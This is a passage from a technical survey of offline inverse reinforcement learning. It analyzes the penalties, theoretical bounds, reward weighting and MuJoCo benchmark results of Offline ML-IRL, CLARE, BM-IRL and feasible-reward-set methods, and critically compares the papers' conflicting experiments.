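The formula also gives no reason to use a penalty. Cᵤ appears only in C, where it increases the amount of data required, so setting U to zero in the sand example would lower N from 4 million to about 1.6 million. In MOPO and MILO, by contrast, the proof depends on the penalty. The guarantee for Offline ML-IRL covers only how well the policy fits the expert's actions in the expert's states, so it cannot reflect any benefit from caution in other states.

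### How the reward absorbs the penalty

The penalty can also distort the learned reward. Zeng and colleagues do not discuss this effect, and the following calculation is not from their paper.

Suppose the expert makes a single choice between actions a and b, and picks a 80% of the time. The diverse data contain b often but a rarely, so U is −1 for a and 0 for b. Under the softmax policy, the difference between the two values of r + U must equal the logarithm of the odds:

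(r(a) − 1) − r(b) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The fitted reward gap is therefore ln 4 + 1 ≈ 2.39. With the penalty in place, the policy picks action a 80% of the time, as it should. If someone later uses the reward without the penalty, perhaps after collecting more data on action a, the predicted probability of a is 1/(1 + e^(−2.39)), or 92%. If the penalty had applied only to action b, the reward gap would have been 0.39 and the prediction without the penalty would have been 60%.

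The expert had no reason to avoid a, because the uncertainty is in the learner's model. Offline ML-IRL nevertheless models the expert as sharing that uncertainty, so it infers an especially high reward for a from the expert's frequent choice of it.

Penalties that are equal for all actions in a state would cancel in this example. More generally, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains that an expert's choices determine only the differences between the Q-values within each state, not their level. Economists, who call the same softmax model dynamic discrete choice, fix the level by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. An anchor doesn't remove the distortion here. If b is the anchor, with a reward of 0, the fitted reward for a is still 2.39.

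Over many steps, the problem also affects the policy. The surrogate contains r and U only as the sum r + U. If the reward could take any value at any pair, it could cancel the penalty everywhere, and the best policy would be the same as without a penalty. For a reward with a separate adjustable value for each pair, the penalty only changes where training starts. Training with U from a reward of zero produces the same sequence of policies as training without U from a reward equal to U.

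The penalty U can have a lasting effect if something keeps the learned reward from cancelling it. A neural network reward cannot easily reproduce every irregularity in U, and training ends after a limited number of updates. MILO has a stronger safeguard in theory, because its penalty can be far too large for a cost function to cancel.

The effect also depends on where the penalty falls. If it falls on state-action pairs that the expert avoids, the penalty and the reward updates both steer the learner away from them. But if it falls on pairs that the expert uses, the penalty keeps the learner away, and the updates raise the reward until the learner returns. The distortion is therefore smallest when the diverse data cover the expert's behavior well.

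### Results with few demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using three D4RL datasets per task as diverse data and hiding the recorded rewards. They describe the main expert set as 5,000 demonstrations, but these are individual transitions. Each trajectory contains 1,000 of them, so the set consists of five trajectories. The scores are average returns over six random seeds:

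| Task | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | BC | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

BC and ValueDICE each have one score per task because they learned from the expert data alone. Zeng and colleagues also reran CLARE, which scored much lower in most settings.

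The advantage is largest on HalfCheetah, where Offline ML-IRL reached 92% of the expert's return with medium-expert data, compared with 37% for BC. On Hopper with medium data, Offline ML-IRL scored below BC and 20% below ValueDICE, although Zeng and colleagues call the gap small wherever their method does not come first. The Hopper results also varied widely between seeds, with a spread of 717 for Offline ML-IRL and 539 for ValueDICE.

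Scores rose with better coverage in all three tasks, as the theory predicts. Zeng and colleagues say that with medium-expert data their method nearly matches the expert. This is fair for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d the method reached only 78% of the expert's return.

They repeated the tests with one and ten expert trajectories. With medium-expert data as the diverse set, the returns were:

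| Task | Method | 1 trajectory | 5 trajectories | 10 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline ML-IRL | 3,366 | 3,347 | 3,351 |
| Hopper | BC | 844 | 2,801 | 3,237 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline ML-IRL | 10,812 | 11,231 | 11,276 |
| HalfCheetah | BC | 2,799 | 4,472 | 4,936 |
| Walker2d | Offline ML-IRL | 4,049 | 4,201 | 4,364 |
| Walker2d | BC | 1,248 | 2,329 | 2,823 |

Offline ML-IRL did almost as well with one trajectory as with ten, which is strong evidence that it suits small demonstration sets. The small difference also means that extra demonstrations could not make up for gaps in the diverse data. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the return stayed between 7,600 and 7,800 regardless of the number of trajectories. On Hopper with medium data, the return rose from 1,751 to 2,453 with five trajectories and then levelled off at 2,461, while ValueDICE reached 3,443 with ten.

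Half of the medium-expert dataset, about a million transitions, comes from an expert-level policy. That is 200 times as many transitions as the five demonstrations contain. They are not labeled as expert data, but the algorithm's dynamics model learns from all of them, so the medium and medium-replay results are closer to a situation where expert behavior is scarce.

BC's scores also depend heavily on the experiment. With five trajectories on Walker2d, BC matched the expert in Shao and Guo's tests but reached only 43% of the expert's return in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Offline ML-IRL's large margins over BC on Walker2d may therefore be due as much to this version of BC as to Offline ML-IRL itself. On HalfCheetah, BC did better in Zeng and colleagues' tests than in Shao and Guo's. Zeng and colleagues give BC's spread on HalfCheetah as 2,835.55 with both five and ten trajectories, so at least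 one of these figures is probably a copying error.

The experiments do not compare Offline ML-IRL with MILO, the closest method that also uses diverse data and a penalized model, or with a version of Offline ML-IRL without the penalty. The theory does not justify the penalty either, so the penalty's contribution remains unclear, although the earlier experiments with MOPO and MILO make it plausible that it helps.

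The experiments also relied on MOPO settings that Lu and colleagues had tuned on the same benchmark with known rewards, which an imitator does not have.

Other researchers treat the dynamics model as the method's main difficulty. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes Offline ML-IRL as the state of the art, but gives it the true transition probabilities in its benchmark because they are hard to estimate in high-dimensional problems. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the maximum-likelihood objective but applies conservatism to the Q-function instead of the model, much as conservative Q-learning does.

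### Reusing the learned reward

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a learned reward is useful beyond the data that produced it. They learned a reward with medium-expert data, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay dataset, and trained a new policy on the labeled data with MOPO, without further use of the demonstrations. This policy performed about as well as one that Offline ML-IRL trained directly on the medium-replay data.

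The reward therefore contains enough information to train a policy on different data for the same task. However, this is an easy test for absorbed penalties because medium-expert data cover the expert well. The penalties on the expert's state-action pairs should be small, so the reward has little to absorb. Learning the reward from medium data and transferring it to medium-expert data would be a harder test.

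The robot's body and the physics also stayed the same, so the experiment does not show that the reward would work in a changed environment. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues tested the online version in changed environments, where its rewards led to better policies than rewards from earlier methods did. For such transfers they recommend a reward that depends only on the state, because it is less sensitive to changes in the dynamics. Such a reward also could not directly cancel a penalty on a single action. The reward network in Offline ML-IRL, however, takes both the state and the action as input.

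## CLARE: making the learned reward conservative

MILO and Offline ML-IRL both apply their penalty while the policy trains, so the cost or reward they learn is not itself conservative. Anyone who reuses Offline ML-IRL's reward must add a new penalty. CLARE (conservative model-based reward learning), which Yue and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, builds the conservatism into the reward instead. It uses the same kinds of data as the other two methods.

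### How a learned reward fails outside the data

Suppose an expert drives at 40 to 50 km/h and prefers 50. A reward of 0.1 per km/h ranks the recorded speeds correctly, but it also gives 15 for driving at 150 km/h, three times the reward at 50. Because of this reward extrapolation error, a policy that maximizes the reward will drive as fast as the car allows.

Online IRL would correct this reward once the learner tried 150 km/h. A dynamics model helps only in states that its rollouts reach. If the model wrongly predicts that the car can't exceed 60 km/h, no rollout reaches 150, and the reward's error there goes unnoticed until the real car accelerates.

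Yue and colleagues blame the demonstrations' narrow coverage, combined with neural networks flexible enough to output almost any value outside it. There are also no recorded rewards to check the learned reward against.

### The reward loss

CLARE trains a dynamics model on all the data, then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy inside the model. For the current policy, it adjusts the reward r to reduce

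L(r) = Z · average r on model rollouts − average r on expert pairs − average of β(s, a) · r(s, a) on all recorded pairs + Z · ψ(r)

The first two terms, which lower the reward on the learner's rollouts and raise it on the expert's pairs, come from maximum-entropy IRL.

The third term is new and gives every recorded state-action pair, expert or diverse, its own weight β. A positive β raises the reward on that pair and a negative β lowers it.

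Z is 1 plus the average β. It makes the total downward push on the rewards equal to the total upward push, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the sum of the first three terms unchanged. The regularizer ψ, which is the squared reward in the experiments, stops the rewards from growing without limit.

If β is 0 everywhere, Z is 1 and the loss is that of maximum-entropy IRL inside a learned model, so everything CLARE adds to the reward is in β. CLARE's adjustment of the reward broadly resembles COMBO's adjustment of Q-values.

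### The occupancy measure CLARE aims for

Let E(s, a) be a pair's share of the expert data, D(s, a) its share of all the data together, and ρ̂(s, a) its share of the learner's rollouts in the model. Leaving out the regularizer, the loss multiplies r(s, a) by

Z · ρ̂(s, a) − E(s, a) − β(s, a) · D(s, a)

This is Z times the difference between ρ̂(s, a) and

ρ\*(s, a) = [ E(s, a) + β(s, a) · D(s, a) ] / Z

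Each update therefore lowers the reward where the learner's share exceeds ρ\* and raises it where the share falls short. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL uses E(s, a) in place of ρ\*. Yue and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the one whose occupancy measure in the model is closest to ρ\*, apart from the effect of the entropy bonus. The proof requires β to be at least −E/D, since ρ\* would otherwise be negative somewhere. The regularizer determines the measure of closeness. A fixed limit on the reward's size gives total variation distance, and a squared reward gives the chi-squared divergence.

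The squared reward also shows what the caution amounts to for a single pair. If CLARE averages r² over equal parts of recorded and simulated pairs, the best reward for the current rollouts is

r(s, a) = [ ρ\*(s, a) − ρ̂(s, a) ] / [ D(s, a) + ρ̂(s, a) ]

A pair that occurs in the rollouts but not in the data has ρ\* = D = 0, so its reward is −1, however common it is in the rollouts and however well the model predicts it. A pair that makes up 3% of the target, 1% of the data and 1% of the rollouts has a reward of +1.

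Under this formula, the reward would shrink to zero as the learner approached the target, leaving little to reuse. In practice, CLARE keeps rollouts from earlier policies in the comparison. Yue and colleagues do this for stability, but it should also help the final reward distinguish the target from the learner's earlier mistakes.

### The bound on the return gap

To choose β, Yue and colleagues start from a bound on how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Let J be the average reward under a policy's occupancy measure, which is the return times 1 − γ, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. The gap J(expert) − J(learner) is then at most

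2γ/(1 − γ) · average model error on the learner's pairs in the model + 2 · TV(ρ̂, E) + 2 · TV(E, ρᴱ)

where ρᴱ is the expert's true occupancy measure and model error is the total variation distance between predicted and real next states.

The proof first bounds the gap by twice the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures in the real environment. It then splits this distance into three parts. The first is the distance between the learner's behavior in the real environment and its behavior in the model, which is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average model error because one wrong prediction can shift every later state. The second is the distance between the learner's behavior in the model and the recorded expert pairs, and the third is the distance between those recordings and the expert's full behavior.

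The third term depends only on the demonstrations, so no choice of policy can reduce it. The other two can conflict. If the expert passes through a region that the model predicts badly, following the expert increases the first term and avoiding the region increases the second. A policy can lower the first term by favoring well-recorded pairs, where the model is usually more accurate.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the model error is multiplied by 198, so an average error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, while the gap itself can never exceed 2. The bound also covers only finite state and action spaces, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A finite list of recordings has a total variation distance of 1 from any continuous distribution. On a robot with continuous states and actions, the last two terms would therefore add up to 4, and the bound would always hold because the gap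 is at most 2.

### The optimal weights

Let c(s, a) be 2γ/(1 − γ) times the model error at the state-action pair (s, a). Suppose the learner moves a small probability m from an expert pair to some other pair. The distance term grows by 2m, because the learner now visits the expert pair too little and the other pair too much, each by m. The model-error term falls by m times the expert pair's c minus the other pair's c. The move therefore reduces the sum of the two terms only if the expert pair's c exceeds the other pair's by more than 2.

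The best target follows directly. It drops every expert pair whose c is more than 2 above the smallest c, and divides the freed weight equally among the recorded pairs with the smallest c. All other pairs keep their share of the expert data. If Δ is the extra weight for each pair that gains, the weights that produce this target are

- β = Δ / D(s, a) for the pairs with the smallest c
- β = −E(s, a) / D(s, a) for the dropped pairs
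- β = 0 for the rest

The second value exactly cancels a dropped pair's weight in the expert data. Because the target only moves weight around, Z is 1.

With γ = 0.99, a difference of only about 0.01 in model error changes c by 2. In the sand example, the faulty model has an error of 0.1 for moving out of A. The target keeps this action at γ = 0.9, where c is 1.8, but drops it at γ = 0.99, where c is 19.8.

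Dropping it exposes a gap in the proof. Yue and colleagues minimize the bound over all possible distributions, including ones no policy can produce. At γ = 0.99, the expert spends about 1.2% of its discounted time moving in A. The target would divide this between staying in A and staying in B, about 0.6% each. But an agent that starts in A and never tries to move spends about 9% of its discounted time there before it slips onto the sand. So no policy reaches the target, and the policy closest to it may not be the one with the lowest bound.

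The bound also doesn't depend on how good the replacement actions are. Total variation distance counts every departure from the expert equally, so the freed weight goes to whatever the model predicts best. If the diverse data contain parked cars, which are very easy to predict, and the model predicts the expert's fast corners poorly, the target can move weight from cornering to staying parked.

### The practical rule

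The true model error is unknown, so CLARE uses MOPO's noise estimate, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Pairs whose estimate is at or below a threshold u count as certain, and the rest count as uncertain.

In continuous spaces, CLARE treats each recording as a separate pair, with a share of 1/n of all the data and, if it comes from the expert, 1/nᴱ of the expert data. Here n is the total number of pairs and nᴱ the number of expert pairs. The weights become

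- β = (uncertain expert pairs / certain pairs) · n / nᴱ for certain pairs
- β = −n / nᴱ for uncertain expert pairs
- β = 0 for uncertain diverse pairs

For example, a dataset might have 10 expert pairs and 90 diverse pairs, with 80 of the 100 pairs certain. Each expert pair starts with 10% of the target. If 2 expert pairs are uncertain, their combined 20% is split equally among the 80 certain pairs, so each receives 0.25%. Of these 80 pairs, 72 are diverse, so the diverse data receive 18% of the target. If 8 expert pairs are uncertain instead, 80% is redistributed and each certain pair receives 1%.

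| | 2 expert pairs uncertain | 8 expert pairs uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| β for certain pairs | 0.25 | 1 |
| β for uncertain expert pairs | −10 | −10 |
| Certain diverse pairs | 72 | 78 |
| Target weight of each certain expert pair | 10.25% | 11% |
| Target weight of each certain diverse pair | 0.25% | 1% |
| Diverse data's share of the target | 18% | 78% |

In the second case, the learner mostly imitates the diverse data, whatever their quality. In general, the diverse data's share of the target equals the fraction of expert pairs that are uncertain times the fraction of the certain pairs that come from the diverse data.

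If the model is certain about every expert pair, β is 0 everywhere, the target is the expert data alone, and CLARE reduces to maximum-entropy IRL in the model. If the model is uncertain about every expert pair, the target contains only diverse data.

Changing the threshold u moves CLARE between these extremes. Yue and colleagues describe a small u as more conservative, and it does keep the learner where the model seems reliable, but it also removes more of the expert's behavior from the target. If the diverse data are poor and u is too small, the learner picks up poor behavior in familiar states.

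### An added pull on the policy

In their experiments, Yue and colleagues also constrain CLARE's policy directly by adding the behavior cloning (BC) loss on a subset of the recorded pairs to the policy's training loss, with a weight of 0.25. MILO adds the same loss on the expert's pairs only, whereas CLARE draws its subset from all the offline data, so the BC loss can also pull the policy toward mediocre behavior.

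Yue and colleagues say that the pull has no theoretical guarantee but speeds up training. None of their ablations removes it, which makes it hard to tell how much of CLARE's caution comes from the reward. In each iteration, the reward network takes 5 small gradient steps, while the policy takes 10,000 with the pull in effect. Since CLARE converges in 5 to 10 iterations, the reward network takes only about 25 to 50 steps in a whole run. (The run takes less than an hour on one computer.)

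### Results with 10,000 state-action pairs

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four MuJoCo tasks with only 10,000 state-action pairs from D4RL. These were either all expert pairs, or half expert and half medium or random. The main competitors were BC and IQ-Learn, a model-free method that learns a single Q-function and derives both the reward and the policy from it. The scores are average returns over seven random seeds. For the mixed datasets, the third column gives the return of the medium or random data:

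| Data | Task | Return of the data | CLARE | BC | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 2 | 2,874 | 18 | 257 |
| Expert and random | Hopper | 18 | 1,892 | 110 | 524 |
| Expert and random | Ant | −64 | 1,960 | −428 | −247 |
| Expert and random | HalfCheetah | −505 | 1,114 | −87 | 124 |
| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,613 | 1,674 | 1,677 |
| Expert and medium | Hopper | 1,423 | 2,135 | 947 | 2,050 |
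| Expert and medium | Ant | 3,969 | 3,879 | 2,146 | 222 |
| Expert and medium | HalfCheetah | 4,668 | 4,889 | 2,375 | 2,958 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 |
| Expert only | Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 |
| Expert only | Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 375 |
| Expert only | HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 |

CLARE had the highest score in 11 of the 12 settings, and IQ-Learn had the highest on Hopper with expert data. CLARE's advantage was clearest with random data, where no other method scored close to it on Walker2d or Hopper. But CLARE matched the expert only on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, its return was less than half the expert's even with 10,000 expert pairs.

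The competing methods' scores are a reason for some caution about the comparison. AVRIL and EDM, two other offline methods, scored about 1,000 and −3,000 on Ant with all three datasets, so they seem to have learned almost nothing from the data. BC scored 242 on HalfCheetah from 10,000 expert pairs. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, it scored 4,936 from the same number of pairs, about as much as CLARE did here. Zeng and colleagues used a somewhat better expert and took their pairs from complete trajectories, whereas Yue and colleagues drew theirs at random from the dataset.

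The comparison with MOMAX tests whether the reward itself needs to be conservative. MOMAX runs COMBO inside maximum-entropy IRL, so its Q-values are conservative but its reward is not. Its return never exceeded 114 in the 12 settings. Yue and colleagues conclude that simply combining existing methods does not work. The result supports their approach, but they built MOMAX themselves as an example of a naive combination, and a better-tuned version might perform better.

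### What the diverse data contribute

To see whether the diverse data help, Yue and colleagues started with 5,000 expert pairs and added 5,000 pairs of varying quality:

| Task | No added data | Random added | Medium added | Expert added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 |

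(The main results give 2,874 instead of 2,974 for Walker2d with random data, so one of the two is probably a typing error.)

Medium data helped almost as much as extra expert data on Ant and HalfCheetah. Random data made little difference on three tasks and hurt performance on HalfCheetah. This would be expected if the target gives weight to well-predicted state-action pairs regardless of their quality.

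In another test, Yue and colleagues kept 50,000 medium pairs and varied the number of expert pairs:

| Task | Return of medium data | 2,000 expert pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,668 | 4,754 | 5,207 | 7,866 | 10,930 | 11,122 |
| Hopper | 1,423 | 1,990 | 2,508 | 2,992 | 3,571 | 3,566 |
| Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,440 | 4,753 | 4,982 | 4,978 | 4,991 |
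| Ant | 3,969 | 3,375 | 3,969 | 4,386 | 4,798 | 4,911 |

CLARE reached expert level, but on HalfCheetah it needed 50,000 expert pairs, the equivalent of 50 full episodes. With 2,000 pairs, it performed at about the level of the medium data on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Someone with only a few demonstrations might therefore do about as well by cloning the medium data.

### Tests of the threshold, the weights and the reward

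Yue and colleagues tried u = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in each of the 12 settings and reported the best score. The best value was 0.6 in nine settings and 0.4 in three. A poor choice could reduce the return by more than half. On Walker2d with expert and random data, the return was 2,990 at u = 0.6 and 1,083 at u = 0.8. On HalfCheetah with the same mixture, it was 1,119 at u = 0.6 and 453 at u = 0.4, possibly because the smaller threshold moved more of the target to random behavior.

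In a separate test with 10,000 expert pairs, the CLARE paper varies u from 0.1 to 1 and reports that performance improved as u decreased. But in its table for that number of pairs, 0.6 beat 0.4 on three of the four tasks, so this isn't a general rule. The paper also says that the effect varies by task and that u needs tuning. However, choosing u by the resulting score, as with MOPO's settings, requires tests in the real environment.

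In a test with 5,000 expert and 50,000 medium pairs, removing the weights β made performance worse and training less stable. This test is the most direct evidence that the weights help, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

Yue and colleagues also tested the learned reward on its own by using it in place of the true reward to train a new policy online with soft actor-critic. The policy learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's conservatism. This is a tougher test of extrapolation than the one Zeng and colleagues ran, which relabeled another offline dataset, because an online learner explores far beyond the original data. If the learned reward had been very high somewhere outside that data, the new policy could have found it.

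However, the environment was the same as before. Building caution into the reward also means that a state-action pair can have a low reward either because the expert avoids it or because the original model predicted it poorly. Someone who later collects more data can't tell which from the reward alone, and would have to relearn the reward to remove the outdated caution.

### A rerun with very different results

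When Zeng and colleagues compared CLARE with Offline ML-IRL, CLARE failed on two of three tasks. With five expert trajectories, it scored 841, 437 and 623 on HalfCheetah with medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data, while the expert scored 12,175. On Hopper it came close to the expert, and with medium-expert data it beat Offline ML-IRL by 3,350 to 3,347.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures to the distribution CLARE tries to match. They argue that when there are few expert demonstrations and many diverse transitions, CLARE matches the distribution of the combined data and so fails to imitate the expert. They add that matching a distribution inside an inaccurate model can't produce a good reward.

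The weights support only part of this argument. Suppose half of the expert pairs are uncertain and all the diverse pairs are certain. With 5,000 pairs of each kind, the diverse data make up 33% of the target. With 5,000 expert pairs and a million diverse ones, they make up 50%. Adding more diverse data cannot raise this share, because it never exceeds the fraction of expert pairs that are uncertain. Even a huge diverse dataset therefore makes up most of the target only if the model is uncertain about most of the expert pairs.

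That could have happened in the rerun with medium data. Zeng and colleagues trained the dynamics model on the diverse transitions alone, whereas Yue and colleagues also included the expert pairs. A model trained only on data from a half-trained runner may well be uncertain about a fast one. This is less likely with medium-expert data, although the expert-level transitions in that data came from a different policy than the demonstrations did.

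The returns provide a second test. If a policy really matched the occupancy measure of all the data, it would earn about as much as the data do on average. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, list average scores for these datasets on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The table puts CLARE's returns from the rerun on a similar scale, with Yue and colleagues' random data as 0 and Zeng and colleagues' expert as 100:

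| Task | Diverse data | CLARE's return in the rerun | CLARE's score | Score of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 3,015 | 85.8 | 44.1 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 2,888 | 82.1 | 6.8 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,350 | 95.4 | 72.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 841 | 10.6 | 40.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 437 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 623 | 8.9 | 70.3 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 237 | 4.4 | 62.0 |
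| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 292 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 960 | 17.8 | 81.0 |

Only HalfCheetah with medium-replay data fits the explanation. On Hopper, CLARE did far better than the data it was supposedly matching. In most of the other settings it did far worse, so it was not successfully imitating anything. The pull on the policy can't explain these failures either. In the rerun, the pull may have acted almost entirely on diverse pairs, which made up more than 99% of the medium data and demonstrations combined. But copying medium behavior on HalfCheetah should still earn over 4,000.

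The explanation fits Yue and colleagues' results better than it fits the rerun's. With 2,000 expert and 50,000 medium pairs, CLARE's returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d were within 2% of the medium data's. The match on HalfCheetah may be partly a coincidence, because CLARE also earned a return of about 5,000 there from expert pairs alone.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two experiments differed in several ways that could have affected the results. Yue and colleagues sampled isolated expert pairs, as Chang and colleagues did in their tests of MILO, and such pairs cover more of the expert's behavior than a few complete trajectories do. The diverse datasets Yue and colleagues used were far smaller, at 5,000 to 50,000 pairs. But a larger dataset should improve the dynamics model, and Offline ML-IRL did well with the same transitions and demonstrations that CLARE failed with.

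Tuning is a more likely reason. Yue and colleagues chose the threshold u separately for each dataset, based on the final score. Zeng and colleagues refer to CLARE's official code but give no value for u in their description of the experiment. Because CLARE rescales uncertainty to lie between 0 and 1, a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. For example, a few extremely uncertain transitions among a million could push the rescaled values of nearly all the others toward 0. Every expert pair might then count as certain, β would be 0 throughout, and CLARE would lose the weights that stabilized it in Yue and colleagues' tests. This is only a conjecture, but rerunning CLARE on the same data with several values of u would test it.

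The number of demonstrations had uneven effects in the rerun. On Hopper with medium data, CLARE's return rose from 1,559 with one trajectory to 3,015 with five and 3,358 with ten. The first figure is close to the medium data's own return of 1,423, as Zeng and colleagues' explanation would predict, but the other two are much higher. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, the return rose from 549 to 960 and then to 3,246. The spread between seeds at ten trajectories was 1,912, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. On HalfCheetah with medium and medium-replay data, the returns and spreads for five and ten trajectories are identical to two decimal places, so at least some of these results are probably copies.

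### Later papers

Later comparisons have not resolved the conflict. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares its method with CLARE but takes CLARE's scores from Zeng and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence about CLARE's performance. It describes the target more accurately, as a mixture of expert and diverse data in which the weight of a diverse pair depends on how familiar the pair is to the model. The paper predicted that CLARE would do worse than its own method because CLARE needs a larger expert dataset, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results for different numbers of expert pairs.

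CLARE's lead author, Sheng Yue, has since moved to methods without a dynamics model. *OLLIE* lists CLARE among the offline reward-learning methods that depend on complex optimization in a model, and describes them as unstable and sensitive to their settings. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, make the same criticism and add that these methods scale poorly to high-dimensional tasks. If CLARE is that sensitive, a rerun with different data and settings could easily fail.

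Both papers compare against Offline ML-IRL but not CLARE. Offline ML-IRL's results held up well on HalfCheetah, where it scored 89.7 in *OLLIE* with one expert trajectory and medium-expert data. Zeng and colleagues had reported 89% of the expert's return. It did much worse on harder tasks. With ten expert trajectories for a simulated robotic hand, it scored no more than 2 at hammering a nail, opening a door or moving a ball. Yue, Liu and colleagues also tested it on seven tasks with camera images, and it scored 0 on all of them.

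## Conservative reward learning without an uncertainty penalty

MILO, Offline ML-IRL and CLARE all estimate where the dynamics model is unreliable, and their results depend on the quality and tuning of that estimate. A method can instead add caution by training the dynamics model to predict bad outcomes, keeping a set of possible rewards rather than choosing one, or learning a Q-function that gives low values to actions absent from the data.

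### Learning what the expert believes

A driver who brakes early may dislike speed or may believe that the road is icy. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues estimate both the expert's reward and the expert's own model of the environment. They look for the combination that maximizes

average over the data of [ log π(a | s) + λ · log P̂(s′ | s, a) ]

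Here P̂ is the expert's presumed dynamics model, and π is the optimal softmax policy for the reward in that model. The first term is the likelihood of the expert's actions. The second comes from a prior, and λ expresses how accurate we believe the expert's model is.

Without a prior, the data aren't enough to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its preferences. In the sand example, one agent may believe moving out of A succeeds with probability 0.8 and get no reward for moving. Another may believe the probability is 0.7 and get a reward of 0.11 for moving. The two agents agree on the value of every action, so they behave identically.

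A high λ makes the learned policy cautious. Zeng and colleagues' earlier split of the log-likelihood applies here too. The remainder depends on the model's errors on the expert's state-action pairs, which a high λ keeps small. That leaves

expert's total reward − V(s₀) in the model

The expert's total comes from recorded trajectories, so changing the model does not affect it. Training can therefore increase the difference between this total and V(s₀), the most the learner can achieve in the model, only by lowering V(s₀). The recordings limit how far training can lower V(s₀), and where there are none, the model ends up predicting the worst outcome.

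Suppose an action succeeded in 80% of its recordings, and success leads to a better state. If fitting the recordings has 100 times the weight of lowering the learner's value, the model predicts success with probability 0.798. With equal weights, the prediction falls to 0.55, and with no recordings it falls to 0. The effect resembles a penalty on state-action pairs with few recordings, but it doesn't require estimating the model's error.

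A very low λ has the opposite effect. The model can then fit the expert's actions by exaggerating how well they turn out. Wei and colleagues observed this in a 5 × 5 grid where the expert walks from one corner to the opposite corner. With λ = 0.001, many simulated moves were diagonal steps toward the goal, which the real grid does not allow. Higher values of λ produced fewer such moves and a more accurate reward.

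Wei and colleagues tested two versions on the MuJoCo tasks. BM-IRL follows the full objective, while RM-IRL assumes a high λ and trains the model to fit the data while lowering the value of the learner's rollouts. In each setting, both versions used ten expert trajectories and one of three D4RL datasets for the task. They outperformed behavior cloning (BC), ValueDICE, CLARE and Offline ML-IRL in six of the nine settings and were close to the best in two others. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, Offline ML-IRL was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suspect that worst-case training was too conservative there because the data covered little of the expert's behavior.

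BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings, but its performance alternated between nearly optimal and mediocre during training. The scores for competing methods come from the Offline ML-IRL paper, whose four authors also worked on the BM-IRL paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The method still needs tuning. Wei and colleagues gave the worst-case term a weight of 0.01 and the data term a weight of 1. They reported that too small a worst-case weight led to severe model exploitation. But the same weights worked across all nine settings, which is an advantage over penalties that need adjusting for each dataset.

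The theoretical guarantee is less helpful because it includes a factor C, the largest ratio between the learner's and the expert's occupancy of any state-action pair. C is infinite if the learner enters a single state that the expert never visits, so the theorem assumes that severe distribution shift does not occur.

### Estimating a set of rewards

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) estimate the feasible set of rewards rather than choosing a single reward. This set contains every reward for which the expert's policy maximizes expected return. Checking whether a reward belongs to the set requires predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently from the expert, which limited data may not show.

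Suppose staying in B earns 1, moving in B earns k, and everything else earns 0. The clumsy agent never moves in B in its 1,000 transitions. If moving in B never left the sand, the expert's choice to stay would be optimal only for k up to 1. If moving always led back to hard ground, staying would be optimal for k up to about 2.10, because the agent would have to cross again.

| Reward k for moving in B | Is the expert's policy optimal? |
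|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Yes, wherever the move leads |
| Between 1 and 2.10 | Depends on where the move leads |
| Above 2.10 | No, wherever the move leads |

In reality, moving in B succeeds with probability 0.6, which puts the limit at 1.66. More data from the clumsy agent would never reveal this. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can learn the exact feasible set from data with partial coverage. They estimate two other sets instead. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit every environment consistent with the data (k up to 1 here), and the super-feasible set contains those that fit at least one (k up to 2.10). These are the tightest inner and outer limits that the data allow. (Their proofs use a finite horizon without discounting, but the reasoning is the same.)

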